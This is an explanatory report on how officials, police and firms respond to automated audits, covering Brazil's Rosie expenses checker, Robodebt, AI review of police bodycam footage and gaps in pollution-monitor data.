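# How powerful people respond to AI systems that audit them

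## What automated scrutiny is and where the powerful can resist it

An automated audit system collects records of someone's conduct, scores them using fixed rules or machine learning (software that learns to score from past examples), and passes suspicious cases on for action. Tax authorities and banks have long used such systems to check ordinary taxpayers and customers. More recently, governments, journalists and volunteers have used them to check people in authority, such as legislators claiming expenses, officials declaring their assets, police officers and judges, as well as companies bidding for public contracts. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, an overview from U4, a Norwegian centre that studies corruption, lists high-risk tenders, fake bidders and officials' conflicts of interest among the things these tools can detect.

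People with authority sometimes act before an audit produces its result. Some correct their conduct. Others withhold records, learn to pass the test without changing what they do, install a friendly reviewer or close the programme. In *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption*, Zinnbauer counts procurement and fraud detection among the areas where AI has worked, and organisational resistance among the obstacles it has not overcome. Where people can resist depends on the parts an audit needs in order to work, which are easiest to see in a small audit.

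### An expenses checker, link by link

Members of Brazil's Congress pay for meals, fuel, flights and car hire, then claim the money back. The office that handles the claims receives more than 20,000 a month. In 2016 three friends with IT skills started the project Operação Serenata de Amor (Operation Love Serenade) and built Rosie, a program that checks the claims. Two people from the project describe its design in the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*. Odilla and Veloso (2024), in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, interviewed its creators and volunteers and followed what happened to its findings. Together the two accounts cover all six links of what one can call the audit chain: data, measure, auditor, finding, consequence and mandate.

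The data come from the Brazilian state. Congress publishes each expense claim with its receipt, and the tax authority publishes the owner, address and trading status of the company that issued the receipt. Volunteers can request more data under the Access to Information Law. They still lacked records of family ties, which would show whether a member of Congress had hired a cousin's firm, and they struggled to tell apart people with the same name.

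To develop a measure, the group read the reimbursement rules, worked out how a member might get around them, and listed the traces each trick would leave in the records. One is alcohol on a receipt, since public money may not pay for it. Another is a pair of purchases that puts the same member in two cities at the same hour. None of these traces is misconduct in itself. Corruption is hidden, so it can only be measured indirectly, but a good indirect measure can come close to expert judgement. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) presents an index computed automatically from the text of municipal audit reports. In samples where the human coders closely agreed, the index accounts for about 72% of the variation in researchers' hand-made counts of corruption. The index still differs from the coders' counts, and what the auditors wrote down also differs from what the officials did.

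The auditor is the program together with the people who run it. Rosie produces flags, which are cases it marks as suspicious before anyone has confirmed them. In January 2017, after Rosie had flagged thousands of claims, the group running it spent five days checking them one by one.

A flag becomes a finding once somebody has confirmed it and others accept it as true. The project had trouble at this step. It sent the lower chamber 587 requests questioning 971 reimbursements. The understaffed department responsible replied with a standard letter telling the volunteers to contact the politicians directly, and the group received 62 answers.

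When the group turned to the Federal Court of Accounts and to prosecutors, it learned that a loss had to exceed BRL 10,000 or BRL 76,000, depending on the case, to justify an official procedure. An inflated lunch claim falls far below both thresholds. One of the founders then broke the group's rule against publicising names and set up a Twitter account that posted each suspicious claim with the name of the member who had made it. Odilla and Veloso's interviewees say they turned to public shaming only after the official route had failed.

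The last place the powerful can resist an audit is its mandate, meaning the legal authority, contract and money that let it exist. Rosie's authority came from the transparency law, and its money came from donors. The first appeal drew 1,286 people and beat its target of BRL 61,280 (about $17,000) by 30%. Support later fell without Congress having to act. By July 2021 the project had 155 donors and was raising 62% of the BRL 4,500 it needed. The founders had handed it to a larger organisation, Open Knowledge Brazil, and left, and Rosie was no longer a priority there.

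*Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2021) divides the chain more coarsely, into input data, algorithm design and institutional implementation. The finer division is useful because most of Rosie's difficulties arose in the institutional part, where a missing reply, a legal threshold and a lack of money call for different remedies.

How far the powerful can resist an audit also depends on who runs it. *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2022) distinguishes "top-down" tools, run by governments, from "bottom-up" tools, run by citizens, charities or journalists. Rosie was a bottom-up tool, so Brazil's legislators had no control over its code, but they had plenty over the records and over what happened after a flag. In a government-run audit, the people at the top may also appoint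 the auditor, sign the contract and approve the budget.

### Who counts as powerful

In this report, powerful people are those who can change the audit as well as their own conduct. Officials often have this power because they write the rules, keep the records and choose the inspectors. Firms own the data about themselves and can afford long litigation. Organised professions, such as judges, doctors or police officers with a strong union, control expertise that an auditor needs and can collectively refuse to cooperate.

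Benefit claimants have almost none of this power to resist. Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated audit of welfare recipients. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully reported zero. The software then raised a debt. About 526,000 people received debt notices, and raising debts this way was unlawful. A legal clinic director interviewed in the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* pointed out that the scheme in effect made recipients prove that they owed nothing. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme drew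 heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, but debts based solely on averaging did not end until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging failed to stop the scheme in between. An audit of legislators would probably not have survived three years of such opposition.

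Warehouse work offers a second contrast, because both the workers and their employer were audited. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Employee monitoring* explains that each employee of Amazon France Logistique carries a scanner, and every scan feeds indicators of that person's quality, productivity and idle time. Employees can work faster or slower but cannot rewrite the indicators. The French data protection authority inspected the company and fined it €32 million over the monitoring. Unlike its packers, Amazon could contest the result. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and held some of the real-time tracking lawful.

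Powerful people can usually resist automated scrutiny more than others can, but the difference is one of degree. A warehouse union can bargain over scanners, and a junior legislator with no allies may be nearly as exposed as a claimant.

### Which response attacks which link

Each link fails in a different way, so the forms of resistance can be grouped by the link they attack. The table gives hypothetical examples for an expenses checker like the Brazilian one.

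| Response | Link under attack | How it might look |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Data | The chamber stops publishing receipts, or publishes them in a form no program can read |
| Gaming | Measure | A member splits one lavish dinner into three modest receipts |
| Capture | Auditor | Party leaders choose who sets the thresholds and who reviews the flags |
| Delegitimization | Finding | Members persuade the public that the program is partisan or full of mistakes |
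| Legal action | Consequence and mandate | A member sues to avoid repayment, or asks a court to rule the whole audit unlawful |
| Cancellation | Mandate | The chamber ends the contract or cuts the budget |

Selective use is an aggressive form of capture in which whoever controls the audit targets rivals and spares allies. Köbis and colleagues regard this as a serious danger of government-run tools, especially where the rule of law is weak. It is hard to see from outside because the auditor looks busy and effective.

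A member who splits a receipt needs no help and protects only themselves. Cancelling an audit usually takes a coalition, but it protects everyone the audit covered, including people who didn't help cancel it.

### When resistance pays

A simple model shows why better detection can provoke resistance where weak detection did not. It starts from the assumption in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose an official gains G from misconduct and has a probability p of being detected and punished with a sanction S. Continuing is then worth G − pS to the official, while stopping is worth zero.

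Suppose an official gains G = 100 from misconduct, faces a penalty of S = 400 if caught, and has a probability p = 0.1 of being caught. Continuing is worth 100 − 40 = 60, so the official continues. If an AI system raises p to 0.6, continuing is worth 100 − 240 = −140, and stopping is better. Stopping becomes the better choice once p exceeds G/S, which is 0.25 here.

A powerful official can also spend something to push p back down. If p returns to 0.1, misconduct is worth 60 again, so resisting is better for the official than stopping if it costs less than 60. Getting p down only to 0.2 leaves 100 − 80 = 20, so the official would spend no more than 20 on that. Any of the six responses could lower p, and so could an ordinary bribe to the person who reviews the flags.

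This assumes that the official can still stop. Many audits examine past conduct, such as a house an official has already bought or a contract they have already steered, and it is too late to stop that. Reducing p from 0.6 to 0.1 then cuts this official's expected loss from 240 to 40, so weakening the audit is worth up to 200, more than three times as much as before. The model therefore predicts the strongest opposition to audits of past conduct, and it suggests that an amnesty for old offences, whatever its other faults, would reduce that opposition.

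Heavier penalties deter new misconduct, but they do not solve the problem because they give people who are already compromised more reason to resist. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that theories of law enforcement have largely ignored what offenders do to avoid getting caught. His "detection avoidance principle" states that a sanction discourages the offence but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on concealment. In the example above, doubling S to 800 means that the official with a past to hide will pay up to 400 to bring p back to 0.1. For the official who is still free to stop, the same doubling cuts the value of resisting from 60 to 20.

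In *Deterrence and avoidance*, Nussim and Tabbach (2009) identify conditions under which more enforcement or punishment increases crime because offenders can invest in avoidance. They find that improving the lawful alternative reduces both crime and avoidance. In the small model, if honest service were worth 30 instead of zero, the most an official would spend on resistance would fall from 60 to 30.

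Suppose next that the cheapest effective response is to repeal the audit law, at a cost of 300 in lobbying and favours. No single official with 60 at stake will pay that, but ten such officials can split the cost and pay 30 each to protect 60 each. Audit programmes that cover many officials at once therefore provoke resistance, provided the officials can coordinate.

Organizing a repeal is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Repeal protects all ten officials whether or not they contribute. Six contributors at 50 each are enough to make it worthwhile, so every official would prefer to be one of the four who pay nothing. This is the free-rider problem, and if everyone waits for the others, the audit stays in place. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, names two conditions, either of which can overcome the problem. The group may be small enough for members to notice each other's contributions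 and bargain over them, or it may have "selective incentives", which reward members who contribute or penalize those who don't. For example, unions can make membership a condition of employment. Medical and legal associations control certification, referrals and insurance. A political party can deny a disloyal member a committee seat or a place on the ballot.

Olson also describes a case in which nobody needs to organise. If one member has far more at stake than the rest, that member may pay for the whole effort, and the others benefit for free. A minister facing a sanction of 1,000 for something already done gains 500 if p falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the minister would pay the bill of 300 alone.

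The same logic largely explains why there was so little outcry over Robodebt. Its victims had a common interest in ending it, but they numbered half a million, were scattered and short of money, and no one person's effort was likely to change the outcome. Olson observes that the unemployed "are nowhere organized for collective action", whereas doctors and lawyers usually organise before labour unions emerge. He concludes that collective action tends to favour people who are already established.

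### Resistance without guilt

The model's main weakness is that it treats every official as an offender protecting a gain. Some people resist on principle, because the audit is inaccurate or unfair. Anyone who fought income averaging in 2017 was right about both the arithmetic and the law. In the Amazon case, a court agreed with part of the company's argument.

Opposition to an audit is poor evidence of guilt, because honest officials can also have a selfish reason to resist. Suppose an official has gained nothing improperly but faces a 5% risk that the system will wrongly flag them and that the flag will not be overturned. With S = 400, the expected loss is 20, and the official would give up as much as 20 to avoid the audit. Even a fairly accurate system produces many false flags when misconduct is rare. Köbis and colleagues add that a false accusation of corruption carries a particularly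 strong stigma, because the public tends to assume guilt before any court has looked at the case.

The alternatives an objector proposes can help show whether they are worried about errors or about detection. Someone worried about errors should welcome better data, a right of reply or human review of each flag, because these protect the innocent and still expose the guilty. Someone worried about detection will tend to find fault with those safeguards too. The test is imperfect, since either might demand endless review, but it is better than guessing at motives.

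### Which cases reach the record

Nearly everything known about these responses comes from cases that someone recorded, usually because there was a dispute, so quiet acceptance is under-reported. For example, the Rosie project's own research found that members of Congress cut their spending on meals by about a tenth after the program appeared, but no single member's reduction would have made the news.

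Audits that never began create a bias in the other direction. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, note that independent researchers audit the algorithms of online platforms far more often than those used in hiring, banking or policing. They attribute this largely to access. Outsiders can often collect data from a platform, at the risk of a legal threat, but they cannot get the records of a bank or an immigration office. If an organisation withholds all its data, there is no audit and therefore no conflict to study.

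It is also hard to tell why an audit ended. Odilla and Veloso observe that very few initiatives for reporting corruption survive, and that most fade after a burst of attention at their launch. From outside, an audit that ran out of money can look just like one whose targets deprived it of resources. Even when a closure is well known, there may be little evidence of the motive. China's Zero Trust programme cross-checked some 150 protected databases and identified more than 8,700 officials with questionable transactions, out of over 60 million people on the public payroll. A U4 blog post attributes its end to fear of large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, but the motive is still disputed.

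Köbis and colleagues warn that conviction records partly reflect whom prosecutors chose to pursue, and that media reports of corruption partly reflect how free the press is. Reports of resistance to audits have the same biases, so officials will seem to fight their auditors more in countries with aggressive newspapers and open courts than in countries with neither. The known cases are good evidence that a given response happens and of how it works, but they don't show what share of audits meet it. Measuring that would require listing audits when they launch, before anyone knows which will cause trouble, and following every one to its end.

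## When officials and professionals change their behaviour

The best evidence of quiet compliance comes from experiments that compare audited people with similar people who are not audited. Several recent experiments involve American police officers, whose body-worn cameras record what they say to the public. In one large trial, the cameras alone had little effect. Officers' language improved in some departments once software began analysing the recordings, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

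### Cameras that almost nobody watched

American police departments adopted body cameras rapidly from about 2015, and reformers hoped that officers who knew they were on film would behave better. *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* describes how researchers in Washington, DC, tested this. They published their analysis plan in advance, then randomly assigned 2,224 officers to work with or without a camera. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* reports that the cameras had very small effects on use of force, civilian complaints, other police activity and court outcomes, and that these effects could easily be due to chance.

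This is probably because officers had little reason to expect anyone to watch their footage. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, told Asher in *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that properly reviewing an hour of footage takes a person at least an hour, and no department has that many hours to spare. A busy sergeant who has to check five videos a week will probably choose short ones over a six-hour standoff, so the footage that gets reviewed is a skewed sample. Denver7's *Aurora PD to implement new AI review of body camera video* adds that footage was usually reviewed only when something had gone horribly wrong.

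The most often quoted figure, that departments review less than 1% of their footage, comes from Truleo, a Chicago company that sells software to review the rest. NYC PBA's *The NYPD is using AI to analyze body camera footage* quotes it from the company's mission statement. Truleo has an interest in a low number, but one customer gives a similar figure. The police chief of Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, who has only 14 officers, told MIT Technology Review that his required spot checks cover about 1% of the footage his department stores (*AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?*, 2024).

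In the audit chain, cameras supply data, but unless someone reviews the footage, they produce few findings and barely raise the probability p that misconduct is detected and punished. The Washington trial is consistent with this account but does not prove it, because it compared officers with and without cameras and did not test the effect of review. Its results also may not apply to departments that had worse problems to begin with.

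### How the software scores an officer

Truleo's software went on sale in 2021, and about 30 American police agencies were using it by 2024. According to MIT Technology Review, programs of this kind first use speech recognition to break the audio into phonemes, the smallest units of sound, and estimate which words they most probably form. Language-processing software then corrects the rough transcript, and the system flags particular words and patterns in the corrected text.

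Supervisors choose which behaviours the software flags. According to ProPublica, the options include interrupting civilians, swearing, using force and muting the camera. The software also grades each encounter, giving low grades for profanity, insults and threats, middling grades for ordinary competent work, and high grades for explaining the reason for a stop. According to a Truleo employee writing in Police Magazine, empathy, gratitude, questions and formal address ("sir", "ma'am") also count as professional.

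In Richland County, South Carolina, the system analyses a recording 10 to 15 minutes after upload, according to the National Policing Institute's *April* (2025). Officers can open a dashboard at the start of a shift and see their grades from the day before.

Truleo analyses only audio, so if an officer shoves someone and nobody speaks, the transcript may not show it. Analysing the video as well would not fully solve this yet. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in a quarter of cases, AI models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

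### Two trials with different improvements

The strongest evidence that this kind of review changes conduct comes from Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*. They ran randomised trials in two large agencies, the Aurora, Colorado, police department and the Richland County sheriff's department. They registered both trials in advance, which limits researchers' ability to pick out favourable results afterwards. According to a press release reposted as Truleo's *Study*, the sample was 220 officers in Aurora and 180 deputies in Richland.

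The study randomly assigned officers to three groups. The control group carried on as usual. The second group received the software's feedback directly. In the third, a supervisor received the feedback and passed it on. This design separates two ways an audit might work, since officers may improve because they learn something about themselves or because their boss is now watching.

The two agencies improved in different ways. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that Aurora officers' use of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language, which earns a low grade, fell 57% over six months. In Richland, deputies had more encounters that the software graded as highly professional. Adams put the increase in explanatory language at up to about 80%, and Truleo's press release says 82%. The published paper describes the findings overall as "mixed but positive".

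The 57% figure comes from an executive summary that circulated before publication. The Denver Post applies it to all 220 Aurora officers, but the study design included a control group, so it is safer to treat the figure as a rough estimate than as the exact difference between reviewed and unreviewed officers. It is also a relative change. Falls from 70 to 30 incidents per thousand encounters and from 7 to 3 are both 57% drops, but the public would notice the first far more.

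Adams and colleagues link the difference between the agencies to their circumstances. Aurora was under a consent decree, a legally binding agreement to reform its police, while Richland had no outside overseer. This explanation is plausible because a troubled department has more bad language to get rid of. But the two agencies differ in many other ways, and the trial randomised officers within each agency, so it cannot show which of those differences mattered.

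The comparison between the feedback groups is more informative because assignment to them was random. Feedback sent directly to officers did more to increase highly professional conduct, while feedback sent through a supervisor did more to reduce unprofessional conduct. Officers seem willing to learn good habits from a dashboard, but they are more likely to give up bad ones when a supervisor can see their scores.

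### The software marks its own exam

These trials used Truleo's grades as the treatment and measured the main outcomes with the same categories of professional and unprofessional language. This makes the results harder to interpret than if the trials had measured success independently.

Scoring errors are most worrying when the treatment itself causes them. Ordinary errors, such as mishearing one sentence in ten, affect officers in every group and mostly make the comparison less precise. But according to Michigan Public's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), an officer who spends more than 25 words on an explanation earns points for professionalism. An officer who used to explain a stop adequately in 20 words and now uses 26 therefore scores higher, though the driver has learned nothing more. Officers in the control group have much less reason to pad their sentences,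 so the resulting difference between the groups looks like an improvement in policing.

Some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately following the software's rules. Adams wondered whether this matters if the driver still gets an explanation. It may matter little for courtesy, which consists largely of what a person says, but it would matter a great deal for conduct that can only be partly inferred from the words, such as whether the officer had a lawful reason for the stop.

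*Artificial intelligence in police research* tested AI scores on footage that people had already coded for an earlier trial of de-escalation training, and found correlations between the AI and human measures. But those officers were not being shown their AI scores, and a score can track good conduct less well among people who see it regularly. A stronger test would have human coders grade a sample of encounters from officers who see their scores and officers who don't, without knowing which group each officer belongs to.

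### A smaller trial in Arizona

In the third trial, researchers led by Michael White and Aili Malm of Arizona State University worked with the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which together have just under 100 officers, according to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*. Officers were randomly assigned to work with or without Truleo for six months. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* compares the two groups on the software's professionalism ratings and on measures beyond language: use of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

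In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to earn the high professionalism rating, but the differences were not statistically significant. So the trial did not clearly reproduce the Richland result, even on the software's own scale.

Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some of the analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons. These corrections are used because the more tests a study runs, the more likely it is to find a significant result by chance. Six outcomes in two departments make 12 tests. If the software had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level.

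But the trial was small. If the groups were about equal, each had fewer than 50 officers, and force is rare enough that a group that size would have few incidents in six months. A real reduction could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The study also reports Bayesian probabilities, which express how likely an effect is rather than whether it is significant, and concludes that Truleo "may hold promise", which seems about right. The result for force is one of the least secure in all three trials, but it is also the most interesting, because force matters more than phrasing and was also what the Washington trial measured.

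Truleo's studies of its own product show more favourable results. The company cites a 36% reduction in uses of force in Alameda, California, and told MIT Technology Review that monitored officers always score better than a control group. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by legal scholars and the Policing Project at New York University, recommends independent testing of the claimed benefits before governments rely on them.

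### Aurora stops the audit

Aurora's consent decree called for better training and recruitment, and for data on police use of force and racial disparities. In March 2023 the city's attorneys persuaded the council to buy Truleo, arguing that it would help the police comply with the decree sooner. The Denver Gazette's *Aurora looks to AI to monitor police behavior* reports a price of $250,000.

Art Acevedo, the interim police chief who championed the software, had previously worked for the company. He told CBS News Colorado (*Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*) that the contract discussions had begun before he arrived, that the city saw no conflict of interest, and that he had given up his financial interest anyway. In the same report, a policy strategist at the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado objected that the department should have consulted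 the community and the officers it meant to monitor.

The trial ran from July to December 2023. City of Aurora's *Chief Acevedo to Depart Aurora Police Department* (2024) announced on 16 January 2024 that Acevedo was returning to Texas to be with his family. His last day was 22 January. The one-year contract ended in March, and the city did not renew it. The researchers' summary, which included the 57% drop, reached The Denver Post only months later.

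The sequence of events in Aurora doesn't establish that police officers got rid of an audit that worked. The new chief may have had other priorities, and $250,000 a year is a lot to spend on a product without independent results. Seattle and Vallejo, California, are clearer cases of resistance, since both dropped Truleo after their police unions objected. Aurora does show that an audit can lose its mandate while it appears to be improving conduct, even in a city with a legal duty to reform.

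The council also had to decide on renewal before the public evidence arrived, a common problem when a contract lasts one year and an evaluation takes longer. The 57% figure covers only how officers spoke while the software was monitoring them, not what happened afterwards.

### Older evidence from mayors and umpires

The best evidence on how audits affect politicians comes from Brazil. From 2003, its federal comptroller chose municipalities by public lottery and sent human auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Some municipalities were drawn more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares places that had already been audited with places facing their first audit, a difference determined only by chance. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

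That is a modest effect for a full inspection by people who could trigger prosecution. Avis and colleagues also found that an audit made later legal action against a municipality's officials 20% more likely. They attribute most of the fall in corruption to fear of legal action rather than fear of losing votes.

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model on municipal budgets to predict where auditors would find corruption. In their simulations, using its predictions to choose which municipalities to audit would catch almost twice as many corrupt ones as the lottery did, with the same number of audits.

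These simulations, however, used past budgets, written by mayors who had no model to worry about. Targeting also loses an advantage of a lottery, in which every mayor runs the same risk. Under a purely targeted system, a corrupt mayor whose accounts look normal would have little to fear. Keeping some visits random would preserve part of the deterrent and show auditors the cases their model misses.

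Baseball offers cleaner evidence of how monitoring affects professional judgement. In the 2000s, Major League Baseball installed a camera system called QuesTec in about a third of its ballparks to check whether umpires called balls and strikes correctly. Parsons and co-authors (2011), in *Strike Three*, found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers whose race or ethnicity differed from theirs, but mainly where scrutiny was low, and that this bias largely disappeared in the parks with cameras.

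This study avoids the weakness of the Truleo trials. QuesTec graded umpires on the accuracy of their calls, while the researchers measured the gap in calls between pitchers of different races. Umpires could not close that gap just by learning a scoring formula; they had to call pitches more even-handedly. But umpires travel between ballparks, and the bias persisted in the parks without cameras. This is a reason to doubt that Aurora's officers kept their improved manners after the department stopped using the software.

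### Where compliance appeared

The people who improved generally knew about the check and had reason to think it would reach them. Random audits gave Brazil's mayors that reason, and complete coverage gave it to the officers under Truleo. The Washington officers wore cameras but could reasonably assume that nobody would watch most of their footage.

The police also gave up little by complying, since an officer gains almost nothing from swearing at a driver. In the previous section's model, G is therefore close to zero, and even a mild sanction is enough to make stopping worthwhile. A mayor who takes a share of a road contract has much more to give up. The effect in Brazil was far smaller despite much heavier penalties, as one would expect if the gain from misconduct matters, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that it does.

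Pressure from someone the audited party cannot control was helpful but not essential. Aurora had a consent decree, while Richland's sheriff adopted the software without one and his deputies still improved. Richland's deputies probably accepted it more easily because most of its alerts drew supervisors' attention to very good conduct, and the National Policing Institute reports that they were happy with the system. Adams was surprised at how open officers in the trials were to a machine's judgement, and some preferred its impartiality. People have little reason to fight an audit that mostly highlights good conduct, but such an audit may also leave serious misconduct unaddressed. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it does, since the vast majority of Truleo's customers will not publish what the software finds, as its co-founder told ProPublica.

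All of these officers worked for agencies that agreed to a trial and completed it. Departments whose officers objected hardest, as in Seattle and Vallejo, dropped out before anyone could measure an effect. The trials therefore estimate the effect of automated review where police tolerate it, and the effect of imposing it on an unwilling department could be quite different.

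## Withholding the data

An audit needs records, and the people it checks usually make them, store them or both. Police officers carry the microphones that record their conduct. State agencies run the instruments that show whether their air is clean enough, and election officials publish the tables in which statisticians look for fraud. Withholding records is therefore one of the first responses open to the people being audited, and often the easiest. It also attracts less attention than disputing a finding, because nobody has made an accusation yet and equipment failures can also cause records to go missing.

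Whether withholding data works depends largely on how the auditor treats missing records. The audited party gains by losing its worst records if the auditor leaves them out of the calculation, but it has a reason to keep the recording equipment running if gaps count against whoever left them.

### Breaking the sensor

In July 2013 a supervisor in the Southeast Division of the Los Angeles Police Department noticed that a few patrol cars were missing antennas. The cars had video cameras that started automatically with the emergency lights, and officers wore small transmitters that sent their voices back to the car, even from hundreds of yards away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officers tampered with in-car recording equipment, records show* (2014), removing an antenna cut that range by as much as a third. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review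 of Video Recordings of Arrestee Transports, Southeast Area* (2014) notes that the antennas unscrew by hand.

When the department checked the fleet, it found that 72 of the division's 160 or so antennas were missing, along with 20 from cars in nearby divisions. It did not try to identify the culprits because different shifts use the same car each day, and commanders thought an investigation would be futile. They spent about $1,500 on replacements, warned officers at roll call, and ordered them to record at the start and end of each shift that both antennas were in place. Supervisors also made unannounced checks. By April 2014 only one more antenna had gone missing, which is strong evidence that wear and tear did not cause the earlier losses.

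The new rule had gaps. The inspector general examined 40 shift reports from March 2014 and found no sign in 11 of them that anyone had inspected the antennas. The checks also covered only the antennas, and officers could disable the system in other places. That same month, a follow-up audit found that dozens of the transmitters worn by the division's officers were missing or damaged. This time the department opened a formal investigation into whether officers had lost or broken them on purpose.

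The president of the civilian Police Commission, which oversees the department, learned about this in September 2013, and the other members learned months later. Police chief Charlie Beck called the delay in telling them unintentional, and the Associated Press (2014) reported that he and his top aides apologised for it. The timing was awkward. In 2013 a federal judge had ended more than a decade of close monitoring by the Justice Department, partly because city and police leaders promised that safeguards such as the cameras would let the department monitor itself.

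The effect of the missing antennas is unclear. The department knew of no case in which poor audio had prevented it from judging an officer's conduct, but it would not have counted conversations that were out of range. Supervisors made little use of the recordings anyway. In 2010 a commander promised that staff would regularly check rear-seat footage for seat belt use, but the inspector general found that nobody in the division had done so. Officers may still have had reason to fear the system, since recordings that are not routinely watched become important after a complaint or a shooting.

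### Switching the sensor off on bad days

Anyone who checks a division's patrol cars will notice that nearly half the antennas are gone. It is much harder to tell whether someone deliberately took a pollution monitor offline for a few selected days or it had an occasional fault.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollution, but state and local agencies measure whether their own areas meet them. A county that exceeds a limit can face expensive controls on its factories. Each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that pollution on those days was similar to the rest.

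Suppose that over 90 days, the air contains 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on 80 days and 42 on the other ten. The true average is 15.3. If the monitor is off for five of the ten bad days, the recorded average falls to 13.8, even though the monitor ran on 94% of the days. If the whole year followed this pattern, the county would pass an annual limit of 15 when it should have failed. Switching the monitor off altogether wouldn't help, because the EPA can find a violation from as few as 11 days of readings in a quarter.

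*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether this happens. It begins with a case from September 2013, when officials closed two of the three toll lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political retribution, and traffic backed up for days. A monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around the jam, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. A single gap is weak evidence, and this one started three days before the lanes closed.

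A pattern would be more convincing, but to find one the researchers needed to know when officials expected bad air. They used pollution alerts, which local agencies issue to the public based on their own forecasts. Jersey City had 21 alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. The firehouse monitor normally captured data on 88% of days. Within three days of an alert, that figure was about 10 percentage points lower, and on the alert day and the day before, it was nearly 29 points lower. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers moved the 21 alerts to random dates and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

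They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 159 of them, or 11.7%, crossed the usual 5% threshold for significance, while chance alone would produce about 68. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Suspicious monitors were clustered, with 23 among the 86 tested in Phoenix but very few in Chicago and Philadelphia, which also had many monitors. Monitors in counties that were violating the standards, or had violated them before, were 56% more likely to be suspicious than those elsewhere. These figures are good evidence that some agencies skip bad days, but weaker evidence against any particular monitor, since up to about two in five of those that crossed the threshold could have done so by chance.

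EPA officials told the researchers that local agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an episode of pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that if this was maintenance, it still made the monitors miss the peaks. They also trained several machine-learning models to predict missing days from the weather, and none did better than always guessing that the monitor was working, so storms and heat are unlikely to be the cause. None of this establishes intent, but the official record understates pollution and the remedy is the same either way.

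That remedy is to estimate the missing values instead of ignoring them. The researchers did this using other monitors within 20 miles, giving the nearest ones the most weight. On days when the real reading was available, the estimates explained 81% of the variation in fine particles. For the suspicious monitors, estimated pollution was above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missed days. However, only 39% of the missing readings had another monitor close enough to support an estimate.

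The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which covers mostly power plants, is much stricter. If a plant's sulphur dioxide sensor captures less than 90% of hours, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. An operator then gains nothing by losing a bad reading, and Mu and colleagues note that people credit this rule for the programme's near-perfect compliance. In the example above, filling the five missing days with the monitor's highest reading would bring the average back to 15.3. However, an honest agency with a broken monitor would look dirtier than it is.

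Satellites avoid this problem by taking measurements that the audited party doesn't control. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used them to study places where monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) reports that recorded fine-particle pollution in China fell 6% after local governments gave other contracts to the firms that monitored them, while satellite measures did not change. The journal version of the American study (Mu and colleagues, 2026) also assesses remote sensing as a deterrent.

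Satellites work better as a check on ground monitors than as a replacement for them. Clouds block many of their instruments, and researchers have to estimate street-level pollution from measurements of the whole column of air above it. Satellites are also of little use indoors, which is partly why Iran's removal of nuclear inspectors' cameras in 2022 was hard to make up for.

### Publishing numbers that programs cannot read

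Some bodies cannot easily stop publishing their data. Russia's Central Election Commission has put results from individual polling stations online since the early 2000s, and statisticians soon began to use them. *Statistical anomalies in 2011-2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis* (2012) uses data on about 95,000 polling stations in each of two national elections, which the researchers assembled from separate web pages and spreadsheets on the commission's site.

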